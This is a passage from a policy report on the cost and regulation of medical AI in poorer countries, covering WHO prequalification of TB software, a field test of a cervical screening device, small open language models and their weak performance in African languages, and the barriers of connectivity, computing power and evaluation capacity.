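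A maker also can't apply until WHO's TB department has endorsed its product. WHO has completed two rounds of endorsement since 2021, so the maker of a good program that missed the 2025 round may have to wait a long time to apply. WHO can soften such delays. For example, it is letting buyers rely on its older endorsements of molecular TB tests until the end of 2026, a year longer than planned, because it hasn't finished assessing the applications, according to WHO's *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* (2025).

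### Is the extra step worth having?

Mateen and colleagues, whose affiliations include PATH, Ghana's regulator and the African Medicines Agency, argue that WHO based its sample sizes on methods for testing drugs. They say it overlooked newer methods, designed for prediction models, that tailor the number of patients to each product. This is a fair criticism of the fixed minimums, although WHO's draft also told makers to justify their numbers using the study design and the accuracy they expect. Oversized screening studies also require unnecessary laboratory tests, one for each extra participant.

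Mateen and colleagues also object that prequalification doesn't assess whether the software is useful. WHO checks that a program reads X-rays about as well as a person, and leaves health ministries to find out whether using it improves care. WHO treats other products the same way and considers usefulness separately when it writes guidelines. Mateen and colleagues think TB software is an odd place to start under this arrangement, because they believe most of the evidence is against it being good value.

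Finally, they ask what a prequalification listing adds when strict regulators have already approved many of these programs. DeepTek's program has FDA clearance, a European CE mark and WHO's recommendation, so prequalification would be its fourth international approval, before any national registration. A listing could help countries whose regulators have nobody to review software. Ghana has the only regulator in sub-Saharan Africa that systematically reviews AI devices, by Mateen and colleagues' count. But the others could rely on the FDA's clearance or WHO's recommendation. The best argument for prequalification is probably that WHO keeps checking a product after listing it, including when the maker changes it.

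### Does the software pay for itself?

Mateen and colleagues cite two papers on value for money, both from Malawi and published in 2021. The main one reports PROSPECT, a randomised trial of software-read X-rays and HIV testing for adults with a cough, which they interpret as showing that the software isn't cost-effective. Two papers from one country hardly amount to the "substantial evidence" they describe, and results for people with a cough may not apply to screening whole communities.

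The price has also fallen. In July 2026, CHAI and Unitaid, a global health funder, agreed with DeepTek and Delft Imaging on a price of $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray machine. Programmes had been paying $7,000 to $12,000. The new price covers unlimited scans, installation, training and updates.

If one machine had taken all of MSF's X-rays in Manila, the software would now cost about 19 cents a person, or $4.50 for each of the 633 TB cases found, so the licence is a minor expense for a busy programme. With sputum tests at an assumed $10 each, raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved at least $760 per 1,000 people, about four times the licence cost for the same group. The cheaper licence would therefore change the Malawi result only if the licence was a large part of the cost there. The Manila figures don't show that the software is good value, because the project had no comparison group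 and radiologists might have found just as many cases.

A hospital that X-rays only 1,000 people a year would pay nearly $3 a person. CHAI reports that many licences have expired while donors are cutting funding, and that domestic budgets couldn't cover renewal at the old prices.

### What approval did for buyers

Both companies in the price deal are on WHO's list of six, and the deal is open to public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries. The Global Drug Facility, which buys TB products for national programmes, is now choosing suppliers too. It will invite bids only from makers that meet its quality and technical requirements, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). It seems unlikely that a donor-funded body would negotiate on behalf of 138 countries for software that no independent group had tested, though nobody can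 prove that WHO's approval produced the discount.

There is little sign that formal requirements kept useful TB software out of poorer countries, though they probably delayed some makers' access to donor money. DeepTek, for example, got WHO's recommendation only in the second round (*DeepTek AI solution gains WHO recommendation in global fight against TB*, BioSpectrum India, 2025). Start-ups that looked at the requirements and gave up wouldn't appear in any announcement, so the evidence is skewed towards those that continued. There is a clearer gap for children, as WHO doesn't yet recommend the software for anyone under 15 because the evidence is still emerging.

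TB software is unusually easy to certify because, unlike AI Consult, it looks for one disease and can be checked against a laboratory test.

### A $600 device that wasn't ready

Many clinics in poorer countries screen for cervical cancer by dabbing the cervix with dilute acetic acid, which turns abnormal areas white. Midwives often disagree about what they see. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (Koot, Kabukye and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test of software that assesses photographs of the cervix. The Manipal Academy of Higher Education, an Indian university, built the software into an Android phone that works offline and costs about $600. Midwives used the phone with 1,183 women in Bangladesh and Uganda who had tested positive for the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer.

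The device was not registered in either country, so it couldn't guide treatment. Midwives recorded their own judgement before they saw the software's red or green light, which researchers used only for comparison.

The software had been 98 percent accurate in the laboratory, but its developers had trained and tested it on only 102 images, all labelled by one expert. It did much worse in the clinics. Experts reviewed photographs from 285 examinations and rejected 38 as unusable. The software had classified all 38 anyway, giving 20 red lights and 18 green, roughly the split expected by chance.

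In the usable photographs, the experts saw something abnormal in about 13 percent of women. The figure was 20 percent among women with a red light and 9 percent among those with a green one, so the light did little to identify who needed further examination. Koot and colleagues call the software's 91 percent reliability in ruling out disease high, but the experts saw nothing abnormal in 87 percent of all the women. The midwives did better than the software, since the experts agreed with 31 percent of their positive findings.

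If this version had decided who needed treatment, about one in eleven women with a green light would have gone home with an abnormality that the experts could see. It was therefore right to withhold it from routine care, and the authorities in both countries still allowed research on the device without registration. Screening with it cost an estimated $20.27 a woman in Uganda and $5.57 in Bangladesh. The phone wasn't the main expense. Midwives usually needed an assistant to operate it, and the extra staff raised the cost in Uganda.

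A better version of the device could still be priced out. Its developers would need many more images, a proper trial and registration in each country. WHO currently accepts five types of device for prequalification, and cervical screening software isn't one of them. No one has secured money for routine use of the device. Makers of TB software could expect donors to buy a product that passed its tests, but Manipal would have to pay for the same kind of evidence without knowing whether anyone would buy the device.

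## Small open models and the question of who answers for them

Several teams are trying to put language models on phones so that the models work without a signal, as Manipal's cervical screening software does. Few poor clinics seem to depend on small open models, although people who worry about pricing those clinics out of AI often assume that they already do.

### What clinics run today

PATH's review of decision-support tools, which draws on a network of more than 60 institutions in Africa, Asia and Latin America, doesn't describe any of its featured projects as running on a small open model. The Nigerian phone line ran on GPT-4 and depended on donors for hosting, which makes it hard for Nigeria to sustain. In eight Nigerian hospitals, speech software from Intron Health cut the time clinicians spent documenting each patient from 8.3 minutes to 3.2, but it could do little offline. PATH mentions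 small models mostly in its questions for future research, as a possible way to save energy and work without a connection.

The Kenyan trial also used a closed model over the internet, and closed models gave the best answers in Rwanda. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that only about a third of the health organisations using frontier AI were active in low- and middle-income countries. Simpler kinds of AI remain more common there.

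Small open models do exist for these settings, mainly as prototypes:

- *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar.
- In Uganda, a team at Soroti University retrained a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 27,000 examples covering 50 diseases. *Aletheia* (2026) reports a test on only ten cases. Even ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70 percent.
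- Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested a maternal-health assistant based on Google's Gemma. Clinicians accepted 147 of its 150 answers. On an Android phone with 6 GB of memory, half the answers took more than 14 seconds.

Okenla and colleagues report the most encouraging result of the three, but they designed the test questions themselves, and nobody has yet shown what happens when midwives use the assistant with patients.

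### How much model fits on a phone

Developers measure a model's size by counting its weights, which they also call parameters. Each parameter normally takes two bytes of memory. Compression, which engineers call quantisation, stores it less precisely, often in half a byte. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, estimate the memory that a compressed model needs as

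gigabytes = billions of parameters × 0.5 × 1.15

where the 1.15 allows for the software around the model. A model with 4 billion parameters (4B) needs about 2.3 GB, which leaves room for everything else on a 6 GB phone. Without compression it would need over 9 GB.

Munim and colleagues gave each model 207 case reports from a European radiology library. For each case, the model read the patient's history and a written description of the scans, then picked a diagnosis from a list.

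| Model | Memory when compressed | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | not public | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | not public | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18 GB | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 20 GB | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 GB | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 GB | 76.3% |

The three-point gap between Gemma 4 and GPT-5.1 could be due to chance, since there were only 207 cases. Further training (fine-tuning) on 1,895 older cases from the same library raised Qwen3.5 35B's score to 87.9 percent. An open model on one good graphics card can therefore come close to a large closed model at this task.

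But the task was in English, and a specialist had already interpreted the scans. Munim and colleagues also ran the open models through hosted services, so the compressed copies that would fit in the listed memory may score differently. Most of the clinicians in Harvard's survey worked from phones rather than computers with an 18 GB graphics card.

Phone-sized models do much worse than larger ones. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models on structured medical questions, many of them multiple-choice, in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 77 percent. Its open Gemma 3 27B averaged 59 percent, and the phone-sized Gemma 3 4B averaged 38 percent.

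Real hospital records are harder than exam questions. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 8B to 24B on French records at Lausanne University Hospital. They call the setting resource-constrained, although their server had three graphics cards with a total of 72 GB of memory. The best models almost always found an unrelated fact planted in a long discharge letter. On ten real neurology cases, however, no model's diagnoses or treatment plans satisfied the clinicians. Xu and colleagues didn't test a large closed model, so it's unclear from their results how much the models' small size contributed to the problem.

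The best language models scored 0.34 out of 1 at finding names and other personal details. An older type of program that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 0.94, so a clinic with one narrow task may not need a language model.

### Hausa, Swahili and Zulu

Small models' performance drops much more than large models' when the language changes. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because treatment lasts six months and stopping early promotes drug resistance.

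The team ran five compressed models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on local hardware and one large closed model over the internet. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored each answer against Nigerian guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one. The local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The closed model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

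Some of the local models' failures were obvious, such as no answer or an answer in Swahili. Fluent wrong answers are more dangerous, because a health worker might act on them. The raters disagreed about what counted as harm. In the original ratings, 38 percent of the local models' Hausa answers were harmful, but this fell to 25 percent once the team settled on a rule. Neither figure is precise, because there were so few questions, but the second rater, working independently, also found a wide gap between the local models and the closed one.

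*HealMed* (2026) is a larger test that shows the same pattern. Medical experts checked 1,000 questions in each of nine languages. On the questions with fixed answers, the five closed models averaged between 79 and 84 percent across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and no open or medically specialised model scored above 60 percent. On average, models scored 29 points lower in Zulu than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and only 6 points lower in Thai.

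Both studies probably exaggerate the gap a buyer would face today. The closed models in *HealMed* include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, while most of the open ones are older. Four of the five local models in the Hausa test date from 2024. Someone needs to repeat these tests with the newest small models.

Training a model in the languages it will be used in also helps. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on medical material in all 12 of the study's languages, and its average score rose from 44 to 62 percent, higher than the untuned Gemma 3 27B's. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so the gain with real patients might be smaller.

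Medical fine-tuning without attention to language is much less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that several medical models did worse than the general models they came from. In Lausanne, clinicians found invented information in 2 of 20 translations by Phi4, a general model, and in 11 of 20 by its medical version, Meditron3-Phi4, which a buyer might have chosen because it sounded safer. Xu and colleagues trace Meditron3-Phi4's poor translations to a fine-tuning process that cut outputs short.

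### How an adapter becomes the maker

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) advertises strong scores on a health test and suggests that open models could matter especially in global health, but it also says the models "are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". Because OpenAI claims no medical purpose for the models, it has nothing to certify. It also has no commercial reason to claim one, since a clinic that downloads the weights pays it nothing.

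The same is true of closed general models, since OpenAI didn't build GPT-4o as a medical device either. But Penda could ask OpenAI for technical advice, and a customer with a contract can demand notice of changes. The publisher of an open model may not know a clinic is using it.

Responsibility therefore passes to whoever turns the model into a medical tool. EU law treats a company as the manufacturer if it makes a device, or has one made, and markets it under its own name. Giving the device away doesn't necessarily remove the manufacturer's duty. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Nigerian organisation HelpMum adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using public health material and anonymised chats. HelpMum offers the resulting models as MamaBot-Llama and Vax-Llama. If HelpMum presented them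 as tools for diagnosis or treatment, a law like the EU's would treat it, rather than Meta, as the manufacturer.

HelpMum would then have to vouch for a model it mostly didn't build. It could show that the material it added was representative, as Kenya's guideline requires, but only Meta knows exactly what went into Llama. Device standards let makers include software that someone else wrote for another purpose, if they assess and control the risks. This works well for a database, but when the borrowed software is a language model, it does most of the medical reasoning.

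A team that offers one adapted model in four languages and two compressed sizes has eight versions. If it updates them twice a year, it has 16 to check. If each needed 1,500 assessments at the Rwandan doctors' rate, checking them all would cost about $220,000 a year. A regulator could reasonably accept a smaller test when only the compression changes, but the Hausa and Lausanne results are a good reason not to assume that evidence for one version applies to the next.

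A clinic can avoid these requirements by downloading a general model and letting its staff ask it questions. No one has sold a medical product, and if the advice harms a patient, the health worker or the clinic will probably be liable under ordinary negligence law. Strict duties for organisations that adapt models could make this route more attractive. HelpMum, for example, had Nigerian doctors assess its models without knowing which was which. If certification were too expensive for an organisation like HelpMum, Nigerian nurses might instead use plain Llama, which nobody had checked for their work.

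### Devices that hospitals make themselves

European law has a partial answer for hospitals that build their own tools. A hospital may make a device and use it on its own patients without going to a notified body. It still has to meet the basic safety requirements, run a quality management system and document the device's design and performance. It must also publish a declaration, review how the device performs in use and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well.

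This would suit a teaching hospital that wanted to adapt an open model. It would save less than it seems to, because fees are the smaller part of the cost and the hospital still has to write the documents. European hospital laboratories, which make many of their own tests under a similar rule, have long complained about the paperwork.

Xu and colleagues recommend that each hospital define the task, build a test set from its own records, measure performance and study the failures. Lausanne has a data science centre to do this, but a district hospital in Uganda is unlikely to have even one person who could.

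A more serious problem for poor countries is that the exemption doesn't let a hospital pass its device to another legal entity. Fifty independent district hospitals could download the same weights, but each would have to adapt them into its own tool and produce its own file. A country that borrows the European rule should probably drop this restriction, so that one teaching hospital can maintain a tool for the others and take responsibility for it.

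### What a fixed file makes easier

Open weights also make AI easier to check. The weights file stays the same unless someone changes it, and anyone can compute a short code from it, called a hash, that changes if even one number in the file does. A regulator could publish the hash of the version it tested, and a clinic could then confirm in minutes that it had the same one.

Buyers of most medical devices can't test the product themselves. According to the European Commission, the company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial silicone for several years, although its notified body had approved medical-grade silicone. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. A surgeon could hardly have tested the silicone before each operation.

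Users of a closed model have to trust the company that runs it. Some companies offer fixed, dated versions, which helps, but customers can't inspect the weights, and the company will eventually retire each version. The evidence from an expensive trial then applies to a product nobody can use. A health ministry can keep using an open model for as long as it has machines to run it.

Outsiders can also test an open model without asking permission. The Hausa study needed 256 assessments, two for each of 128 answers. At the Rwandan doctors' rate, these would cost about $2,350, plus the time to write the questions. Oladimeji and colleagues released their questions and scoring code, and set the models to always choose the most likely next word so that others could reproduce the answers. If 50 districts use the same version of a model in the same language, all of them can learn about its problems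 from one such test. Published questions become somewhat less useful over time because developers may train later models on them.

The result carries over to the districts only if they keep the same weights, instructions, reference guidelines, compression and software. Changing any of these can change the model's answers, so the test should cover them all together.

If Nigeria changes its recommended malaria drug, a model with fixed weights on an offline phone will keep giving the old advice until someone updates it. A company that runs a closed model can correct a dangerous fault for every user at once, but no one can recall an open model from phones that rarely connect. The app that Okenla and colleagues tested synchronises when the phone reconnects. A maker could use such a connection to collect error reports and send corrections, but a clinic that only downloads the weights doesn't get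 this service.

### When weak advice is better than none

A weak model can help a health worker who would otherwise be wrong, but it can also talk one out of a correct decision. Let q be the chance that the health worker is right alone, and a the chance that the model is right. Let g be the chance that a mistaken worker accepts good advice, and b the chance that a worker who was right accepts bad advice. If the two make their mistakes independently, the model changes the share of correct decisions by

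(1 − q)ag − q(1 − a)b

When workers are equally likely to accept good and bad advice (g = b), the model helps only if it is right more often than they are (a > q).

At Penda, physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits without AI, so q is about 0.65. The other values in the table are invented, including the assumption that workers accept half of the advice that would correct their mistakes.

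| Model is right | Workers accept half of the bad advice | Workers accept a quarter of the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 2.5 more errors per 100 visits | 4 fewer |
| 85% of the time | 10 fewer | 12 fewer |

The weaker model is harmful in the left column and helpful in the right, so its value depends on whether workers can recognise bad advice. Less-trained workers have more to gain because they make more mistakes on their own, but they may also be worse at spotting the model's mistakes. The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed emergency is far worse than a needless referral.

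For a nurse who works in English and has no signal, a well-tested small model could plausibly be better than nothing. The local models in the Hausa study did fairly well in English, but so many of their Hausa answers were wrong or harmful that a nurse working in Hausa would probably be better off without them.

A clinic that can't afford or reach a large model also has options other than a small one. The Safe Delivery App, for example, gives birth attendants text, animations and videos offline, without a language model. In a randomised trial in Ethiopia that *MAM-AI* cites, the app more than doubled birth attendants' skills in managing heavy bleeding after birth. An offline language model for midwives should have to outperform the app before a health ministry pays for it.

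## Whether regulation is the main barrier

Comparing rich countries with poor ones can't show whether safety requirements are the main barrier to medical AI in poor countries. If they were, AI should be less common where the rules are stricter. Rich countries have both the strictest rules and most of the advanced tools, but they also have more money, electricity and doctors, which could hide any effect of the rules.

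### How thin the rules are

At the end of 2024, 30 of 197 countries and territories (15.2 percent) had binding law written specifically for AI. EU members accounted for 27 of the 30. Another 18 countries had drafts, and 56 had non-binding guidelines. In the global South, 60 percent of countries had no law, draft or guidelines, compared with 18 percent in the North.

These figures understate how regulated medical AI was, because ordinary device law often covers it. They are also two years old. Kenya has since added AI requirements to its device guideline, while the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for medical devices until 2028.

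A law also needs a regulator able to apply it. WHO grades national regulators up to level 4, and level 3 means a reliable, well-functioning system. In December 2025, Mateen and colleagues reported that no regulator in sub-Saharan Africa had reached level 3 for medical devices. Only Ghana's was systematically reviewing medical AI, though Kenya's may do so too if it applies its new guideline.

Advances since then have mostly been in other regions or for other products. Singapore became the first country to reach level 4 for devices in March 2026, according to WHO (2026). In August, Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3, though for medicines and imported vaccines, not devices, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). A regulator can be good at checking medicines and still have nobody who can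 judge a test report on software. But WHO's grading tool for device regulators dates only from 2024, so a missing grade doesn't prove that a regulator is weak.

### Why weak rules can both deter and invite

Mateen and colleagues describe two opposite effects of weak regulation. In some places, developers stay away because they can't see a clear path to market. In others, AI tools spread widely with no quality checks or oversight. Both can happen in the same country because they involve different kinds of tool.

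A company that wants to sell diagnostic software to a health ministry needs to know what evidence the regulator will accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that registration costs €30,000 and the company would then earn €40,000. Under clear rules, it enters the market and gains €10,000. But suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the regulator refuses the product or changes its requirements after the company has spent the money. Expected earnings fall to about €27,000, less than the cost of registration, so the company stays out. Clearer rules could make entry worthwhile without being any more lenient.

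Vota (2026) writes in *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs* that health workers already paste patients' symptoms into ChatGPT and that WhatsApp chatbots triage questions about pregnancy. He gives no numbers, but this use could easily spread because it needs no registration or contract. A country with unclear rules could therefore lose the makers most willing to have their products reviewed, while unreviewed tools stay in use.

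Some of the barriers that developers call regulatory thus come from a lack of regulation. When Kenya's Board decided in 2025 that AI Consult was outside its remit, Penda could start its trial without device approval. But a maker hoping to sell a similar tool to cautious county governments would have had no certificate to show them.

### How foreign rules reach countries without their own

Strict rules elsewhere can still affect a country that has few of its own, because many developers build for rich markets first. Rethink Priorities listed 258 organisations working on AI for health, more than 200 of them for-profit, and judged that 73 were very likely to be using frontier AI. It confirmed that 25 of those 73 were active in low- and middle-income countries and 34 were not, but couldn't tell for the rest. It suggests regulatory barriers, payment systems and market size as likely reasons, but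 didn't measure how much each mattered. If a company that starts in the United States later expands to Kenya, it will bring a product designed and priced for American hospitals and tested to satisfy the FDA.

Buyers and regulators in poorer countries then often ask for the foreign approval. WHO's draft specification for tuberculosis software, for example, required evidence that some regulator had authorised the product. Foreign approval may soon count for more. In July 2026, WHO published an interim list of 12 device regulators that may become "listed authorities", whose reviews other countries can use in their own decisions (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*).

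The list should save work for companies that already sell in those regulators' markets. A start-up in Kampala that wants to sell only in East Africa gains nothing from it unless one of the 12 regulators covers its home market or it pays for an approval it otherwise wouldn't need. This is probably the strongest version of the claim that requirements price poor countries out. It fits what makers of HIV tests say about skipping small markets, but it applies mainly to local makers and to products that depend on donors.

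### Tools that need no approval

Software that medical device law usually doesn't cover provides a better test of the claim. If certification were the main obstacle, this software should be common in poor countries. Rethink Priorities found that more than two-thirds of the organisations working on clinical workflow or on analysing medical records were active only in high-income countries. It had the impression that all the disease-surveillance organisations it found were active in poorer countries.

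Tools that streamline hospital paperwork or track outbreaks do not usually need a device certificate, so certification is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference probably comes from money and records, because donors and governments pay for outbreak detection in poor countries, whereas workflow software needs a hospital with digital records and a budget. Some record-analysis tools suggest diagnoses and so might count as devices, and the list came from a search in English that took less than four days. Even so, this comparison is more informative than one between rich and poor countries.

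Another comparison from the same list is harder to interpret. Of 72 organisations using simpler technology, 39 (54 percent) were active in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 34 percent of the frontier group. Certification might explain some of this gap, because whether device law applies depends mostly on what a tool is for, not how advanced it is, and the two groups differ in what their tools are for. About two-thirds of the frontier organisations work on clinical support, which device law often covers, while many of the simpler tools are patient apps, which it may not cover.

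Donors pay for tuberculosis software, and poorer countries use it widely despite the many official checks. Like the evidence on workflow tools, this suggests that regulation is not the main barrier.

### Power, connections and staff

Even the Tony Blair Institute, which argues that excessive caution leads to deaths, treats regulation as one barrier among several. The others include poor data, weak infrastructure, tight budgets, untrained staff, lack of public trust and procurement. Government buyers often favour established suppliers and the lowest price, so they may pass over a tool that would save money later. Kudymowa similarly argues in *What does AI progress mean for health systems* that removing practical barriers will matter at least as much as better AI.

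Connectivity is the easiest of these barriers to quantify. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. It cites two estimates of 4G coverage in 2024, 52 and 65 percent of the population. About 14 percent of rural Africans have no mobile broadband signal. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60 percent of people live within range of a signal but don't use it, mostly because of cost, lack of a suitable device or limited literacy.

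A gigabyte of mobile data costs about 5 percent of average monthly income across the continent, more than twice the UN's target. How much this matters to a clinic depends on the tool. If a text tool like AI Consult sends and receives 100 kilobytes per visit, which is a guess, a gigabyte lasts 10,000 visits. If a clinic sends X-rays of 10 megabytes each to a distant server, it covers only 100 X-rays. For text tools, an unreliable signal is a much bigger problem than the price of data.

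The reliability of electricity also varies widely. Agbeyangi and Lukose describe the grids in Kenya, South Africa and North Africa as relatively stable, though South Africa has a history of scheduled blackouts. In much of West and Central Africa, blackouts happen daily. A charged phone keeps working through a blackout, but a desktop computer or internet router stops unless the clinic has a backup battery.

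These figures cover whole populations, and a clinic may be better or worse equipped than its neighbours. Harvard's survey of clinicians is more direct, though less representative. More than four in five respondents didn't use electronic records, so they couldn't use AI Consult in its present form even if it were free and certified everywhere.

National averages of internet use also don't show whether regulation is the main barrier. Only 48 percent of Kenyans are online, compared with 80 percent of South Africans and 92 percent of Moroccans, yet Kenya hosted the largest trial described so far of a language model in African primary care. Penda, where the trial took place, already had electronic records, managers to coach its staff and an outside funder.

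Some people see a lack of computing power as a deeper problem than regulation. Vota reports that Hannah Cooper Klein, a speaker at a webinar he moderated, considers it negligent to refuse AI in Malawi, which has about one radiologist per 8.8 million people. But she thinks the country lacks the computing capacity to run even a perfect radiology tool. Her claim about capacity is too strong, because researchers ran X-ray software in Malawi for a randomised trial published in 2021. A program that reads one kind of image can run on a single computer.

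Her point is stronger for large language models that serve a whole health system, because these need data centres. Vota quotes the head of the African Telecommunications Union as saying that sub-Saharan Africa has less cloud capacity than Switzerland. Health providers can rent capacity abroad, as Penda does through OpenAI, but their patients' data may then leave the country. Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing parts of a $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States, and the two governments later amended it to say that Kenyan law prevails. For tools that run in a foreign cloud, privacy law may be a bigger legal obstacle than device law.

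Staff shortages limit what even a working tool can achieve. Kudymowa points out that AI may move a bottleneck instead of removing it. If a screening program doubles the number of patients a clinic identifies but the clinic has no more nurses or drugs than before, many of the new patients will have to wait for treatment.

### Horizon 1000

*Horizon 1000* (OpenAI, 2026), a large programme now under way, gives a sense of how these costs compare. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reports that they chose Rwanda to go first, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. They started the programme because sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million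 health workers.

The budget comes to $50,000 per clinic, some of it in kind. The table compares three costs from earlier examples with the total, treating one euro as one dollar and assuming each clinic is as busy as one of Penda's.

| Cost | Amount | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both first European certificates, at the average full cost | $1.26 million | 2.5% |
| One evaluation at the donors' maximum grant | $3 million | 6% |
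| Three years of model fees at four cents a patient | $2.7 million | 5.4% |

Together these would use about 14 percent of the budget and leave about $43,000 per clinic for devices, connections, training and support. A programme of this size could afford certification at European prices. A start-up serving 16 clinics would face the same $1.26 million bill, or nearly $79,000 per clinic, which is more than Horizon 1000 plans to spend per clinic in total. Whether regulation is the main barrier therefore depends heavily on who is trying to introduce the tool.

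Critics of Horizon 1000 have said little about certification. Semafor's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* cites unreliable electricity and internet as concerns, and notes that earlier technology projects struggled once their initial funding ran out. Vota, who calls the programme "a deployment, not a strategy", complains that the founders don't explain where the models will run, who will control the data or what will happen when the pilot ends.

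Of these questions, what happens after the pilot seems the most serious. At Penda's rate, the model fee is only about $900 a year per clinic, but somebody also has to replace broken devices, pay for connections and train new staff. Many licences for tuberculosis software have already expired as donors cut back. If Rwanda's health ministry can't take over the running costs after 2028, its clinics could lose tools that had passed every test.

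TechTrendsKE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems* objects to the timing of the funding, which arrived just after the United States closed its aid agency and other Western governments cut their budgets. Reuters reports a Gates Foundation estimate that aid for health fell by just under 27 percent in 2025. Bill Gates told Reuters that with AI "we can get back on track". Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, was more cautious in September, when it committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports him as saying that AI's efficiencies couldn't make up for the billions that governments had cut. Suzman's view is more believable, because software can't replace the drugs and salaries that aid used to pay for.

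The programme is still at an early stage. According to an allAfrica article by a supporter, the first phase will cover dozens of clinics. *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (allAfrica, July 2026) still described a pilot in Rwanda with a target of 1,000 clinics by 2028, and gave no count of clinics already using the tools. If the programme publishes how many clinics dropped out and why, that could be some of the best evidence yet on which barriers matter most.

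### Who is able to test AI

A regulator that asks for local validation needs someone in the country who can do it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) provides a framework for judging whether such people exist and how independent they are. It separates authority over design (deciding what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models). It also covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, whether the resources are good enough, and whether evaluators can publish and repeat their tests without permission.

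Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators were at most partly independent when Africans designed the tests but others controlled the infrastructure. Only two projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African study of sentiment in text, reached high independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Only three of the 12 projects concerned medicine.

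Computing power is scarce, and the paper cites a UN estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have as much as they need. But some useful tests don't require much. Sunbird's study of speech recognition took about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips, which would cost $80 at an assumed $4 an hour. A study led from Spain, using fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on one consumer graphics card. The African hospitals didn't design the study or analyse the results, and Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

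A harder problem is keeping access to computing long enough to repeat the tests. One benchmark of African languages relied on temporary computing credits from five separate sources. None of the 12 projects documents a permanent team with its own computers and several years of funding. Such a team could check a model each time its maker changed it, but a team relying on credits may have used them up by the second version.

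Working in African languages adds to the cost because models process them less efficiently. Providers also charge in dollars, so a budget in shillings buys less when the shilling falls. As in Rwanda, though, generating the answers costs little compared with paying people to score them. Automatic scoring is least reliable in the languages where it would save the most. In a 2025 exercise run by an international network of government AI safety institutes, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

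Kenya is the network's only African member. Its researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for that exercise and translated material into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show them running any models. It also shows no model runs by Canada in any of the network's three exercises, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the reports may omit some of the participants' work, and either country may have chosen its role.

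The shortage of evaluators affects a national regulator in much the same way as an expensive rule. If nobody local can test a product, the regulator must trust the maker, accept a foreign review or reject the product.

### What nobody has counted

No one has published a count of medical AI products that companies have kept out of poor countries because of compliance costs. Companies seldom announce that they have decided not to enter a market, so Mugalula's prediction about Uganda remains untested.

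Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence cheaply by asking the 34 frontier organisations that Rethink Priorities found were not active in poorer countries whether they had considered entering one, and what stopped them. If most said they had no paying customer there, cheaper certification would bring in few of them. If several had a buyer but withdrew because of registration, they would be the first cases to support the claim that safety requirements price low-resource health systems out of AI. Researchers would need to check the answers against sales forecasts or abandoned applications, because companies have a reason to blame regulators.

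Kenya's new guideline also offers a natural comparison. Researchers could record which tools Kenyan clinics use as the Board starts to enforce it, and whether makers register those tools, withdraw them or move to a neighbouring country with looser rules. The record would have to include the chatbots on health workers' own phones, because otherwise a switch from registered products to unregistered advice would look like a fall in AI use.

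## Matching requirements to risk

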